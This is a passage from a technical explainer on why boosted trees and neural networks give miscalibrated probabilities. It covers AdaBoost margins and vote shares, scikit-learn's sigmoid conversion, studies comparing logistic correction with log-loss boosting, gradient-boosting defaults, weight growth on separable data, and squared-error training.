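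For the five applicants, the worst weighting gives 1/3 to C and 1/6 to each of the others. Each of the three stumps then misclassifies exactly 1/3 of the weight, so no combination of them can give the correct class more than 2/3 of the votes for every applicant. Rudin and colleagues analysed the simplest form of this example, with three cases and three trees that each misclassify a different case, and proved that AdaBoost reaches this maximum.

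The weaker the trees, the closer the ceiling is to an even split:

| Error of the best tree under the worst weighting | Highest possible smallest margin | Share of correct votes for that case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 0.55 |

This fits the 2005 finding that boosted stumps made the predictions closest to 0.5. Schapire and colleagues also found that boosted stumps could not achieve large margins, which they attributed to the stumps' much higher training errors. Full trees can reach larger margins. In the letter experiment, every training case ended up with a margin above 0.5, which in a two-class problem would mean more than 75% of the votes. "Near 0.5" therefore describes boosted stumps fairly well, but the predictions of strong trees may move only part of the way from 0 and 1 towards 0.5.

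If the data are not separable, the ceiling is zero or lower. There is then a weighting of the cases under which every tree errs on at least half the weight, so the correct class gets at most 0.5 of any vote on average under that weighting. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana used boosted stumps as their example of this.

### How close AdaBoost comes to the ceiling

Schapire and colleagues proved a bound on how many training cases can keep a small margin. After T rounds, the fraction with a margin of θ or less is at most the product, over all the rounds, of

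2√(ε^(1 − θ) (1 − ε)^(1 + θ))

where ε is the weighted error in that round. If the best tree errs on 40% under the worst weighting, it errs on at most 40% under the weights that AdaBoost happens to use. Each factor is then at most 0.99 for θ = 0.05. With 4,000 training cases, the number in the 2005 experiments, the product falls below 1/4,000 after about 810 rounds, and from then on no case can have a margin of 0.05 or less.

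The same calculation works for any margin up to 0.1, half the ceiling, but it takes more rounds. With enough rounds, the training case with the smallest margin must have between 55% and 60% of the votes for its correct class. This guarantee requires the errors of the later trees to stay at or below 40%, but in practice they tend to rise.

Whether AdaBoost maximises the smallest margin was an open question for several years. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004), in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, showed that boosting approximately minimises its loss subject to a limit on the total vote weight. They proved that, for both exponential loss and log loss, the solution on separable data approaches the vote that maximises the smallest margin as that limit rises. The limiting vote shares are therefore pulled toward the middle in the same way under both losses, which is strong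 evidence that exponential loss does not cause the centring.

The result describes an idealised path that boosting follows only approximately. AdaBoost adds one tree at a time with its full vote weight, and Rudin and colleagues showed that it does not always reach the maximum margin. Their counterexample has eight training cases and eight trees. They also report that AdaBoost appeared to approach the maximum in other researchers' numerical experiments, so the shortfall may seldom matter in practice.

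Rudin and colleagues add that a low exponential loss does not guarantee large margins. For the five applicants, vote weights of 490 for missed payment, 490 for high debt and 20 for new job make all five predictions correct, with a total exponential loss below one hundred-millionth. The vote share for A is 0.98, but B and C have only 0.51. Equal vote weights of 333 would also bring the loss to practically zero, with a share of 2/3 for A, B and C. On separable data, very different vote shares can thus give almost zero loss, and AdaBoost's result depends on how it reweights the data and adds one tree at a time.

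### From training cases to new ones

The ceiling and the guarantee are theorems about training cases. Breiman's equal proportions and the margins in the letter experiment are observations, also on training cases. The 2005 histograms came from test cases, which played no part in the reweighting. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana cite both Schapire and colleagues and Breiman to explain the shift. Many cases in their test sets did get a divided vote, but none of the theorems here implies that every new case will.

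On any set of cases, however, the average share of correct votes equals the average accuracy of the trees, weighted by their votes, because both averages are taken over the same correct votes, one case by case and the other tree by tree. For the five applicants, the three stumps are right on 80%, 60% and 60% of the cases. The average of these accuracies, weighted by the stumps' votes, is 0.67, which is also the applicants' average share of correct votes after three rounds.

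Suppose that a boosted classifier for two classes whose errors count equally is right on 95% of test cases, while its individual trees are right on 70% on average. The average vote share for the correct class is then 0.70. A calibrated classifier with 95% accuracy would give the correct class an average probability of at least 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The vote shares are therefore miscalibrated and, on average, much too close to 0.5.

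Boosting aims to combine weak trees into an accurate classifier, and the more the classifier improves on its trees, the larger this gap becomes. The same arithmetic applies to bagging when each tree casts a plain vote. But bagged trees learn from ordinary resamples of the data, while AdaBoost's later trees learn from data weighted heavily toward a few difficult cases and so tend to be less accurate on the rest.

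### What scikit-learn reports as a probability

The AdaBoost classifier in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, does not report the vote share itself. According to the documentation page, scikit-learn's *AdaBoostClassifier*, the predicted probability is the weighted mean of the probabilities given by the individual trees. The source code does something else. As of June 2026, the module scikit-learn's *Weight Boosting* uses only the class that each tree predicts. It adds up the votes, divides by the total vote weight and passes the result through a sigmoid. For two classes this works out as

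p = 1/(1 + exp(−2m))

where m is the signed margin. This has the same form as the matching link for exponential loss, but with the score already divided by the total vote weight. Since m runs from −1 to 1, the probability can never be below 1/(1 + exp(2)) = 0.119 or above 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.881.

| Vote share | Signed margin | scikit-learn's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.599 |
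| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.832 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.881 |

The formula hardly changes vote shares near 0.5. It moves those further out closer to 0.5, even though they are already too close to it. More training cannot widen the range of predictions, because the division cancels any growth in the total vote weight.

By default the classifier boosts 50 stumps. If a user replaces them with trees of unlimited depth, the first tree often classifies every training case correctly. The program then stops and keeps only that tree. With a single vote, every new case has a margin of 1 or −1 and therefore a probability of 0.881 or 0.119, however accurate the tree is on new data.

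The lower limit causes the most trouble when positives are rare. A calibrated model's average prediction equals the base rate, so no model with this formula can be calibrated when fewer than 11.9% of cases are positive. On LETTER.P1, with 3% positives, even a classifier whose trees all voted correctly on every case would have a log loss of 0.127, in natural logarithms, compared with 0.135 for predicting 3% for every case.

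## Why boosted trees move toward 0 and 1 when the output is a log-odds

The vote share leaves out the size of AdaBoost's score. The link that theory prescribes keeps it, by reading the score F as half a log-odds:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−2F))

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana call this conversion *logistic correction*. It does not change the trees, their vote weights or the ranking of the cases. With full decision trees, however, it moves the predictions toward 0 and 1, while the vote shares of the same trees cluster nearer 0.5.

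### One score, two links

The five loan applicants from the previous section, whose scores had grown to about 72 or −72 after 300 rounds, show the difference.

| Applicant | Outcome | Vote share, 3 rounds | Prescribed link, 3 rounds | Vote share, 300 rounds | Prescribed link, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | default | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| B | default | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
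| C | default | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| D | repaid | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| E | repaid | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Five training cases can't justify such certainty about new applicants. The scores grow because the three stumps together classify all five applicants correctly. On separable data like this, larger scores always lower the exponential loss, so AdaBoost keeps increasing them.

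How fast the probabilities move toward 0 and 1 depends on the trees. After one round, the prescribed link gives a probability of exactly 1 − ε to the class the tree predicts, where ε is the tree's weighted error. For a stump that is right on 80% of the training cases, this is 0.80, and because a stump is so simple, it will probably do about as well on new cases. A full tree might be right on 99% of its training cases but only 80% of new ones, so the link would give 0.99 after just one round, when 0.80 would be correct.

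Each round multiplies the average exponential loss on the training data by 2√(ε(1 − ε)), where ε is the tree's weighted error. This factor is 0.60 for an error of 0.1 and 0.98 for an error of 0.4. Ten rounds with the stronger trees lower the loss to 0.006, about as much as 250 rounds with the weaker ones. A training case with that loss has a score of 5.1 in favor of its true class, which corresponds to a probability above 0.9999.

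If stumps cannot separate the data, the best values of the scores are finite, and the link can recover sensible probabilities from them. This is how Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana explain why the link works with stumps. But *Boosted Classification Trees and Class Probability/Quantile Estimation* (Mease, Wyner and Buja, 2007) points out that even stumps will eventually separate the training data if some attribute has a different value for every case. For many data sets, therefore, the scores grow without limit with both stumps and full trees, only sooner with full trees.

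### The test of 2005

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared three kinds of output on their eight problems: vote shares, AdaBoost's scores after applying the prescribed link, and the predictions of a version of boosting that minimises log loss directly. The table gives the mean log loss on the test sets (lower is better).

| Output | Boosted stumps | Boosted full trees |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.607 | 0.484 |
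| Prescribed link | 0.469 | 0.560 |
| Boosting with log loss | 0.491 | 0.499 |

With stumps, the prescribed link and log-loss boosting both beat the vote share on all eight problems. With full trees, the prescribed link did worse than the vote share on every problem except ADULT, and on HS it raised the log loss from 0.41 to 0.60. Log-loss boosting of full trees beat the vote share on four problems and did worse on the other four.

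Full trees did badly even though their vote shares were informative. A sigmoid fitted to those shares on separate data lowered the mean log loss to 0.380, well below anything in the table. Running too long was not the only problem, since Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana considered models stopped anywhere from 2 to 2,048 rounds and reported the best ones. They also tried trees with two levels of questions, which outperformed stumps, but the prescribed link was already less effective for these trees than a fitted correction.

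These results separate the effect of the link from that of the loss, which the comparison of AdaBoost with neural networks could not do. With exponential loss, the vote shares of full trees were too close to 0.5, and changing only the link, to the prescribed one, pushed the predictions too close to 0 and 1. Predictions were also too extreme when the trees were trained with log loss and the output was still read as a log-odds. So exponential loss doesn't keep predictions near 0.5 by itself; here, dividing by the total vote weight did. The paper does not test vote shares from trees boosted with log loss. The theorem of Rosset and colleagues suggests that these would also be near 0.5, because on separable data both losses lead toward the same limiting vote.

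### Good classifiers with bad probabilities

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana could not compare predictions with true probabilities, because a test set shows only whether each case was positive. Mease and colleagues simulated their data, so they could make that comparison. They studied *LogitBoost*, an algorithm by Friedman and colleagues that minimises log loss, and AdaBoost with the prescribed link. They mostly used trees with eight leaves.

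Their first simulation used 1,000 training points scattered over a square. The probability of a positive was 1 near the centre and fell steadily to 0 with distance. After five rounds, both algorithms reproduced this pattern fairly well. After 800 rounds, LogitBoost gave nearly every new point a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1, although many of the true values were far from either end. AdaBoost did the same to a lesser degree. The line where the prediction crosses 0.5 hardly moved and stayed accurate.

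The other simulations have 10 or 1,000 attributes. The table gives results after 800 rounds, with a random forest for comparison. "Lowest possible error" is the share of cases a classifier would get wrong even if it used the true probabilities. The last three columns give the average squared difference between predicted and true probability.

| Attributes | Training cases | Lowest possible error | AdaBoost error rate | Forest error rate | AdaBoost squared difference | LogitBoost squared difference | Forest squared difference |
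|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 3% | 23% | 27% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 500 | 22% | 34% | 36% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 3% | 10% | 16% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 22% | 28% | 27% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 3% | 34% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

In the second row, AdaBoost classifies slightly better than the forest, but its squared difference is three times as large. In the last row, every true probability is 0.03 or 0.97, so predicting 0.5 for every case would give a squared difference of 0.22. AdaBoost's squared difference is larger than that, even though it classifies far better than chance. Its probabilities got worse from the first round onward, so stopping early would not have helped. Stumps slowed the decline in this simulation but did not prevent it.

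Mease and colleagues also followed the scores of new cases with true probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8. Under the prescribed link, these scores should be between 0.42 and 0.69. Their median instead rose roughly linearly and passed 6 by round 800, which corresponds to a probability above 0.99999. The scores depended mainly on the number of rounds, so stopping at different rounds could give almost any probability above 0.5 for these cases.

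The third row is the exception. With 5,000 cases, ten attributes and true probabilities mostly close to 0 or 1, AdaBoost's extreme predictions were largely correct. AdaBoost also did well in the fourth row, where the classes overlap more, while LogitBoost did not. These results are further evidence against the idea that one of the two losses, exponential or log, produces extreme predictions and the other produces predictions near 0.5. Both algorithms' predictions move toward 0 and 1, and in these simulations those of LogitBoost, which minimises log loss, usually moved at least as far.

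On real data the true probabilities are unknown, but comparing the average squared error with the error rate can suggest whether a model's predictions are close to 0 and 1. If they all are, each case has a squared error of about 0 if the predicted class is right and about 1 if it is wrong, so the average is about equal to the error rate. On Sonar, a set of 208 sonar readings, the error rate and squared error were both 0.11 for AdaBoost and both 0.16 for LogitBoost. On a set of 1,000 German loan applicants, AdaBoost had an error rate of 0.25 and a squared error of 0.24. About 30% of those applicants were bad risks, so predicting a 0.3 probability of bad risk for everyone would have given a lower squared error, 0.21.

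### Probabilities from nine classifiers

Mease and colleagues propose a remedy, *JOUS-Boost*, which uses AdaBoost only to decide whether a case's probability is above or below 0.5. To test another threshold, they change the mix of classes in the training data so that the threshold corresponds to 0.5.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9, where the odds are nine to one. If the training data contain nine copies of every negative case, the odds of a positive are divided by nine everywhere, and a case at 0.9 moves to 0.5. An ordinary AdaBoost classifier trained on these data separates the cases above 0.9 from those below. Repeating this for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 gives nine classifiers. If a case is above 0.7 but not above 0.8, its estimated probability is 0.75. The classifiers are sometimes inconsistent, so the procedure starts with the classifier for 0.5 and moves up or down through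 the thresholds until the classification changes.

AdaBoost changes the weights of identical cases together, so nine exact copies of a case are equivalent to one case with nine times the starting weight, and the effect of starting weights fades over many rounds. Mease and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the attributes of the copies. Another option is to leave out some cases of the other class, but this uses less data.

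In the simulation with 500 cases and heavily overlapping classes, either version reduced the squared difference from 0.19 to 0.07. On the German loans, leaving cases out reduced the squared error from 0.24 to 0.18. Random forests did slightly better on both, with 0.06 and 0.16. Mease and colleagues do not present their method as the best way to estimate probabilities, but its success supports their diagnosis, because the same boosting algorithm produces reasonable probabilities when they are not calculated from the size of its score.

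### The exchange of 2008

*Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting* (Mease and Wyner, 2008) extended the criticism to the whole account of boosting as a way of fitting log-odds. One of its simulations uses 200 training cases with 20 attributes, five of which affect the outcome, and every true probability is 0.1 or 0.9. With eight-leaf trees, almost all of AdaBoost's predictions were above 0.99 or below 0.01 after only ten rounds, but its error rate kept falling, to about 25% after 1,000 rounds.

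In a published reply, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, who had proposed the log-odds account, reran this simulation with stumps and multiplied each stump's contribution by 0.1. They stopped after 250 rounds, where the average error in the probabilities was lowest. Their predictions were closer to 0.5 than the true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, whereas the original fit had been overconfident. Both fits used exponential loss, treated the score as a log-odds and used data from the same model, so the difference came from the size of the trees, the size of the steps and the number of rounds.

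Bühlmann and Yu replied that boosting often estimates probabilities quite well if one stops it early. In their simulation, which used a single data set of 100 cases, every version they tried overfitted the probabilities when it ran for too long, and LogitBoost with early stopping gave the best estimates. Mease and Wyner repeated the simulation 100 times and disputed what it showed about classification, but they did not dispute the benefit of early stopping for probabilities. Early stopping is a common remedy, but it does not always work. In their 1000-attribute example with Buja, no stopping point helps.

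Freund and Schapire, the inventors of AdaBoost, argued that classifying well doesn't require accurate probabilities. If the true probability is 0.2, an estimate can be off by almost 0.3 and still predict the more likely class. They also noted that once a score classifies every training case correctly, multiplying it by a large enough constant brings the exponential loss arbitrarily close to zero without changing any classification. The multiplication also moves every probability that the prescribed link computes from the score toward 0 or 1.

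Kristin Bennett found a numerical fault that may have made LogitBoost look worse than it is. In the second of Mease and Wyner's two models, LogitBoost stopped reducing its training loss after about 375 rounds because its steps had become too large for such a small loss, and its classification errors then increased. Some of LogitBoost's poor results after 800 or 1,000 rounds could have the same cause. This fault does not explain the extreme predictions that AdaBoost made after ten rounds.

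Most of the exchange concerned why boosting classifies so well, and that question stayed open. The participants disagreed much less about probabilities. Buja and Stuetzle, who sided with Mease and Wyner on classification, accepted that fitting probabilities well requires limiting the training somewhat, which can reduce classification accuracy.

### Gradient boosting with log loss

The programs that most people now use for boosted trees always treat the score as a log-odds when there are two classes and the loss is log loss. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are all forms of *gradient boosting*, which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, set out for a range of losses. With outcomes y of 0 or 1 and p for the current prediction, the method for log loss works as follows:

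1. Give every case the same starting score, the log-odds of the base rate.
2. For each case, compute y − p. This is the slope of the log loss with its sign reversed, and it shows which way the score should move and how strongly.
3. Fit a small tree that groups cases with similar values of y − p.
4. In each leaf, add up y − p over the cases and divide by the sum of p(1 − p), the curvature of the loss. The result is the leaf's value.
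5. Multiply the leaf values by a *learning rate* r between 0 and 1, and add them to the scores of the cases in each leaf.
6. Repeat from step 2, and at the end pass the scores through the sigmoid.

Friedman writes log loss so that the best score is half the log-odds, which puts extra factors of two in the paper's formulas. The programs also differ from the paper in details. For example, XGBoost uses the curvature to choose the splits as well as to set the leaf values.

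Step 4 approximates the best value for the leaf by taking a single step toward it. In a leaf where every case is positive, the best value would be infinite, but the single step is (1 − p)/(p(1 − p)) = 1/p, where p is the current prediction. This is 2 when p is 0.5 and approaches 1 as p approaches 1. The score therefore rises by a limited amount each round, without levelling off.

### How many rounds it takes to reach the extremes

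The effect of the number of rounds is easy to calculate if the same cases share a leaf in every tree. Let c be the fraction of them that are positive and p₀ the starting probability. The leaf value is (c − p)/(p(1 − p)). A small change in the score changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, so the factor p(1 − p) cancels and each round moves the prediction by about r(c − p). After t rounds the prediction is approximately

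p = c − (c − p₀) exp(−rt)

For a pure positive leaf that starts from 0.5, this becomes 1 − 0.5 exp(−rt). The table uses a learning rate of 0.1 and no regularisation (no penalty or other limit on the leaf values).

| Rounds | All cases positive | 80% of cases positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.997 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.99995 or higher | 0.80 |

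After ten rounds, both predictions are well below the observed frequencies, so the model is underconfident on its own training data. After 50 rounds, the prediction for the mixed group has settled at 0.80 and the one for the pure group is close to 1.

In practice, each new tree can group the training cases differently. If the true probability in a region is 0.8, later trees can keep splitting it until the positive and negative training cases are in different leaves. Predictions then move toward 1 for the positives and 0 for the negatives. A new case from the region gets a prediction near 1 or near 0, depending on which training cases it resembles. Training on a proper loss can therefore produce overconfident predictions even when no true probability is close to 0 or 1.

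The approximation fails when the first step is large. If 3% of cases are positive and the scores start from that base rate, the first value of a pure positive leaf is 1/0.03, or about 33. Even when multiplied by 0.1, this value raises the prediction from 0.03 to 0.46 in a single round. XGBoost has an optional limit on the size of a leaf's step, off by default, which might help when one class is extremely rare, according to its documentation.

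### Learning rate and stopping

With a smaller learning rate, the predictions take more rounds to reach the extremes, but the benefit goes beyond this delay. Friedman trained 11-leaf trees on 5,000 simulated cases for up to 1,000 rounds and measured the results on 10,000 others. *Deviance* is twice the log loss.

| Learning rate | Round with lowest deviance | Lowest deviance | Round with lowest error rate | Lowest error rate |
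|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20 | 0.60 | 436 | 11.1% |
| 0.25 | 310 | 0.46 | 967 | 9.9% |
| 0.125 | 570 | 0.45 | 580 | 9.8% |
| 0.06 | 1,000 | 0.44 | 994 | 9.4% |

At a learning rate of 1.0, the predicted probabilities were best after 20 rounds, but the error rate kept falling until round 436. Choosing the number of rounds by error rate would therefore have produced badly overconfident predictions. Every true probability in this simulation was 0 or 1, so extreme predictions were not wrong in themselves. But the model still misclassified some cases near the complicated boundary, and the extra rounds moved its predictions for those cases closer to the wrong extreme.

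Friedman recommends running as many rounds as is computationally practical and setting the learning rate so that the loss on held-out data is lowest near the last round. A small learning rate improved the model much more than multiplying the finished model's scores by a constant did, because a small learning rate also changes the trees that are fitted later. Friedman could not explain why small learning rates help so much.

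### What the programs do by default

As of October 2026, XGBoost by default uses a learning rate of 0.3, trees with up to six levels of questions and a penalty λ of 1 on large leaf values. LightGBM's documentation gives defaults of 0.1 for the learning rate, 100 rounds and up to 31 leaves per tree. Its rt is therefore 10, enough to move a pure group from 0.5 to about 0.99998 if nothing else limits the change. Completing the default run can therefore produce very extreme predictions, unless the user asks for early stopping.

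The starting value matters mainly in short runs. An older version of XGBoost started every case at 0.5, according to a record on OpenML, a public archive of machine-learning experiments. If only 3% of cases are positive, then after ten rounds at a learning rate of 0.1, the model would still predict about 0.20 for a group with the average rate. XGBoost now estimates the starting value from the data for selected losses, and according to its documentation, the choice makes little difference after enough rounds.

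Two of XGBoost's other defaults slow the approach to 0 and 1. The first is the penalty λ, which the program adds to the sum of p(1 − p) before dividing by it in step 4. This shrinks leaf values most where the sum is small, in leaves with few cases or with predictions already near 0 or 1. The second default requires the sum to be at least 1 in any leaf that a split creates. A leaf needs four cases to reach that minimum if their predictions are all 0.5, and 102 if they are all 0.99.

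Suppose 20 positive cases start at 0.5 and have their own leaf in every round. With XGBoost's default learning rate and penalty, their predictions reach 0.95 after 11 rounds, compared with 0.98 without the penalty. The sum of p(1 − p) over the 20 cases is then 0.89, below the default minimum of 1 for a leaf, so XGBoost can no longer split them off, and their predictions can rise further only as part of a larger leaf. A group of 1,000 positives would not reach this limit until about 0.999. The defaults therefore restrain extreme predictions much more when they are based on a handful of cases than when they are based on many.

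## Why neural networks move toward 0 and 1, and how the objective changes it

The predicted probabilities of a boosted model that outputs log-odds move toward 0 and 1 with more boosting rounds. Those of a neural network with a sigmoid output tend to do the same during training. This may be because the true probabilities are near 0 and 1, or because the network has fitted its training labels too closely.

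### Certain labels and memorised labels

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, treat problems where the input determines the label separately from problems where chance plays a part. A clear photograph of a cat has one correct label, so a network is right to give "cat" a probability of 0.999. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on what happens after the loan, so even a perfect model would often predict a probability well away from 0 and 1. The letter problems given to the networks of 2005 were mostly of the first kind and the particle physics data mostly of the second, so the networks predicted closer to 0 and 1 on the letter problems.

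A network can also predict near 0 and 1 because it has memorised the training labels, even where the true probabilities are less extreme. Suppose every case in a region has a true probability of 0.8. Like boosted trees, a network can still separate the positive training cases from the negative ones using details unrelated to the outcome, and predict 0.99 for the positives and 0.01 for the negatives. A new case in that region then gets 0.99 four times out of five and 0.01 otherwise, whatever its label. The average log loss on new cases is 1.48, compared with 0.50 for predicting 0.8 every time and 0.69 for predicting 0.5.

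The training data cannot show which situation the network is in, because the training predictions are near 0 and 1 in both.

### Why separable data have no best weights

Once a network classifies every training case correctly, it can lower its log loss without learning anything more about the cases. It only has to multiply all its scores by a constant above 1, for instance by doubling the weights in its last layer. The table shows the effect on one case with a score of 2.

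| Multiplier | Score | Predicted probability | Log loss if positive | Log loss if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 2.13 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 4.02 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.00 |

If every training case is on the correct side, each one's loss comes from the fourth column, and a larger multiplier always lowers the total, so no finite set of weights is best. If one case is on the wrong side, the best multiplier for those scores is finite. For example, if ten cases are each at a distance of 2 from zero and nine are on the correct side, the best multiplier is 1.10, which moves the scores to a distance of 2.20, the log-odds of 0.9.

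In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) call this tendency weight magnification and consider it a key cause of miscalibration in networks. A penalty on large weights keeps them finite, because past some point further growth adds more to the penalty than it removes from the log loss.

### How slowly the weights grow

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow and where they head. They studied *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes every weight by a small amount in proportion to the slope of the loss. Their main theorem concerns logistic regression, which *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes as a network with a single neuron and no activation function. If the data are separable and the step size is small enough,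 the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training case a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For almost every data set the remainder stays bounded, so the first term eventually dominates. The weights grow without limit, but only as the logarithm of the number of steps.

The growth is slow because the slope of the log loss for a positive case is p − 1, which shrinks as the prediction p approaches 1. Consider two training cases with a single attribute x, a negative at x = −1 and a positive at x = 1, and let the score be wx. With a step size of 1, w is close to log(2t):

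| Steps | Weight | Prediction for the training positive | Prediction for a new case at x = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 0.995 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.99995 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 0.9999995 | 0.95 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds 2.3 to the weight. The prediction for the positive training example is almost 1 from early on. The new case lies much closer to the boundary, and its prediction keeps changing for far longer, although further training adds no new evidence about it.

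The direction of ŵ maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training case. The model's weights turn toward this direction because, as the scores grow, the cases closest to the boundary dominate the slope of the loss, just as the cases with the smallest margins dominate AdaBoost's case weights. The training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but the gap between the current direction and the final one shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t.

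The theorem holds exactly for deep networks only in restricted settings, for example when training changes a single layer and the hidden units have stopped switching on and off. The result also depends on the optimisation method. On a small example, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, also separated the training cases but did not approach the maximum-margin direction.

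### The same growth in boosting, and a different output

The theorem covers exponential loss as well as log loss. Soudry and colleagues point out that the two losses behave very differently on non-separable data but identically in the limit on separable data, because both shrink like exp(−yF) for large correct scores. The limit depends on this tail of the loss. Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that losses with much heavier tails do not lead to the maximum-margin direction.

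AdaBoost behaves similarly, except that it sets the vote weight of one tree at a time. Soudry and colleagues relate this difference to how the length of the weight vector is measured. Gradient descent maximises the margin relative to the square root of the sum of squared weights, while descent on one weight at a time, with small enough steps, maximises it relative to the sum of the weights' absolute values. For AdaBoost, that sum is the total vote weight.

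AdaBoost's scores grow much faster than those of plain gradient descent. For the five loan applicants, each new tree kept a vote weight of about 0.72 however small the loss became. With a fixed step size, gradient descent changes a network's weights less and less as the slope of the loss shrinks. Nacson and colleagues found that for a linear model with exponential loss, increasing the step size to offset this also makes the margin converge much faster.

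AdaBoost's predictions are less extreme than a network's, even though its scores alone would make them more extreme, because the vote share divides the score by the total vote weight, while the network passes its score through a sigmoid. Suppose both models give a case a score of 2, and the AdaBoost classifier has a total vote weight of 8. The network's prediction is 0.88, and the vote share is (1 + 2/8)/2 = 0.625. If training then multiplies the network's score and every AdaBoost vote weight by five, both scores become 10. The network's prediction rises to 0.99995, but the vote share is still 0.625 because the total vote weight has also grown, to 40.

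Swapping the losses would not remove the difference between neural networks and boosted trees. On separable data, a network trained on exponential loss would also have scores that grow without limit, and the matching link function would convert them to probabilities that approach 0 and 1.

### What the growth does to new cases

Multiplying the scores leaves every predicted class unchanged, but log loss on new cases suffers. If the maximum-margin boundary puts even one new case on the wrong side, the loss on that case eventually rises in proportion to log t. Soudry and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 without any penalty on its weights and recorded both effects:

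| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the error rate fell by over a quarter. Soudry and colleagues conclude that developers should use the error rate to decide when to stop training and ignore the loss, because they argue that the rising loss does not mean the model is getting worse. This is good advice for someone who needs only the predicted class. For a lender who multiplies the probability by a sum of money, the model at epoch 4,000 is worse than the one at epoch 50 unless a later correction shrinks its scores. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) also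 attributes part of networks' overconfidence to overfitting the log loss without overfitting the classification error.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. After epoch 150, when they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value, the average log loss on the test images began to rise, and so did the calibration error. The loss on correctly classified test images kept falling, so the misclassified ones caused the whole increase. The network's confidence was rising on all the images, including the ones it misclassified.

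When Mukhoti and colleagues used early stopping, choosing the epoch with the lowest calibration error on validation data, the network was better calibrated but made significantly more mistakes.

### Squared error on the raw score

Scores do not keep growing when the loss gives them finite targets. Suppose the network has no sigmoid, and training minimises (F − 1)² for positives and F² for negatives. The loss is zero when every score equals its target, and doubling the scores would then raise it. In the example with two training cases, the line F = (1 + x)/2 hits both targets exactly. The new case at x = 0.2 gets a score of 0.6, and further training does not change it. *Fit without fear* (2021) draws the same contrast in general terms, noting that log loss leads away from solutions that fit the targets exactly.

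A model with finite weights can still memorise its training data. Here the line outputs exactly 0 and 1 for the two training cases, whereas log loss only brings the outputs close to those values. Unlike with log loss, new cases between the two keep intermediate values. The line can also give raw scores that are not probabilities, such as 1.25 at x = 1.5.

Training with squared error can match log loss in accuracy. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared the two on 28 tasks in text, speech and image recognition. Squared error was at least as accurate in 22 of them, even though they used settings that other researchers had tuned for log loss. They changed only the learning rate and, for problems with 42 or more classes, the scale of the loss. They also removed the *softmax* when training with squared error, because it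 seemed to get in the way of training. The softmax extends the sigmoid to several classes by dividing the exponential of each class's score by the sum of these exponentials. Hui and Belkin measured accuracy but not calibration.

Two later tests of calibration came to opposite conclusions. Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023), in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, found that standard squared error made networks strongly underconfident. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 97.7% of the predictions were correct, but the expected calibration error was 75 percentage points. (With several classes, this measure usually compares the probability of the predicted class with the share of correct predictions.)

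The conversion explains this result. Hui and colleagues trained the raw scores toward 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and then put them through a softmax that had played no part in training. With C classes, a network that hits its targets perfectly then gives the correct class a probability of only

e/(e + C − 1)

For ten digits, this confidence is 0.23. Subtracting it from an accuracy of 97.7% leaves a gap of 74.5 points, almost exactly the reported error. For a text problem with 20 classes, the same calculation gives 68.3 points, compared with a reported error of 69.2. Hui and colleagues give the formula and show that a larger target for the correct class removes much of the error. With a target of 10 and 100 classes, a perfect fit gives 0.996. The reported confidence therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of target, much as the support vector machine results from 2005 depended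 on an arbitrary rescaling.

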